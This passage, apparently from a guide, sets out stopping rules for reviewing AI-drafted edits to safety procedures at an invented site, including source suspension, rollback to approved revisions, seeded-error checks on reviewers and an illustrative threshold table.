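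Manufacturers have long had rules for when to stop accepting products. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), now cancelled, inspection became stricter when two out of five or fewer consecutive batches failed. It returned to normal after five consecutive batches passed. If five batches failed during stricter inspection, acceptance under the standard stopped until the supplier had corrected the cause. *MIL-STD-1916*, a later standard, also lets the government stop accepting a product until the cause of the faults has been removed. Inspection then resumes at the stricter level.

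A document site could adopt the structure of the 1989 standard, but its numbers are too lenient for a procedure that could hurt someone. If the site formed one batch a month, a faulty source could send bad edits for at least seven months before the standard stopped it. Suspending a source after two returned batches is safer.

The source may be a submitter, an instruction or a version of the AI model, and the site has to record all three for every edit to know which one to suspend. A suspension covers edits still waiting for review as well as new ones. It ends when the submitter has found the cause and a larger random sample of new edits contains no serious errors. People can draft urgent changes themselves during the suspension. The ICO similarly advises organisations to keep a fallback, such as manual work, for when reviewers find a problem that raises doubts about an AI system's competence.

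The ICO recommends having a process to review or overturn past decisions, for example if one reviewer's decisions turn out to be wrong. Someone else would then reread the edits that reviewer approved, starting with those that affect safety.

### Restoring the last approved revision

If a wrong edit has taken effect, the quickest remedy is usually to restore the previous approved revision, which for the valve edit returns the limit to 2.0 bar. Document-control staff then have to withdraw the faulty copies, including printed ones, tell everyone who uses the procedure, and find out whether anyone followed the wrong step.

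The previous revision is not always safe, however. If the same release added the thirty-second wait for a new pump, restoring the old text would remove a step the pump needs. The owner of the procedure has to check the old revision against the present equipment before anyone uses it. If neither version is right, the site should stop the task until an approver has signed a corrected one.

Restoring an earlier version also undoes good edits. An average procedure at the invented site receives more than two edits a month even under the new limit, so going back three months could remove six correct edits along with the error. Related documents may have changed to match those edits. Releasing editorial and technical edits as separate revisions makes it easier to remove only the faulty revision.

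Restoring an old revision is a change, so it needs approval. The site should agree in advance who can give that approval at night or at a weekend, and should practise restoring a harmless procedure. If the practice takes two days, the site needs to find that out before an incorrect 20 bar limit is in force.

### Stopping rules for the invented site

The thresholds in this table are illustrative. A real site would have to set its own based on its measurements and the harm its procedures could cause.

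| Sign | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Review work arriving in a month | More than 102 hours | Return further edits unread |
| Oldest safety-relevant edit waiting | Ten working days | Stop instructions that run across the whole library |
| Seeded errors found in safety-relevant edits | Fewer than 16 of the last 20 | Lengthen these reviews, lower the intake, and reread 20 recent approvals |
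| Share of edits that reviewers return | Half its usual level | Double the next month's seeded errors |
| Serious error found in a batch | One | Return the whole batch |
| Batches returned from one source | Two of its last five | Suspend the source |
| Serious error in force | One | Restore the last sound revision and check every edit from the same source |
| Seeded error missing from the log or the files | One | Release nothing until someone finds it |

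Even a sensible threshold sometimes misclassifies a team. A team that finds 86% of errors, the rate on the assumed curve for one-hour reviews, would score below 16 out of 20 about one time in seven. A team that finds only 60% would do so about 19 times in 20. For safety-relevant edits, a site should probably accept the one-in-seven rate of false alarms, since a false alarm only leads to some extra reading.

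The site should write these rules down before it connects the AI system, and record the reason whenever someone overrules one. Otherwise a manager with a backlog could argue that the fifth missed error was an unfair test, or that the second bad batch had a different cause from the first.
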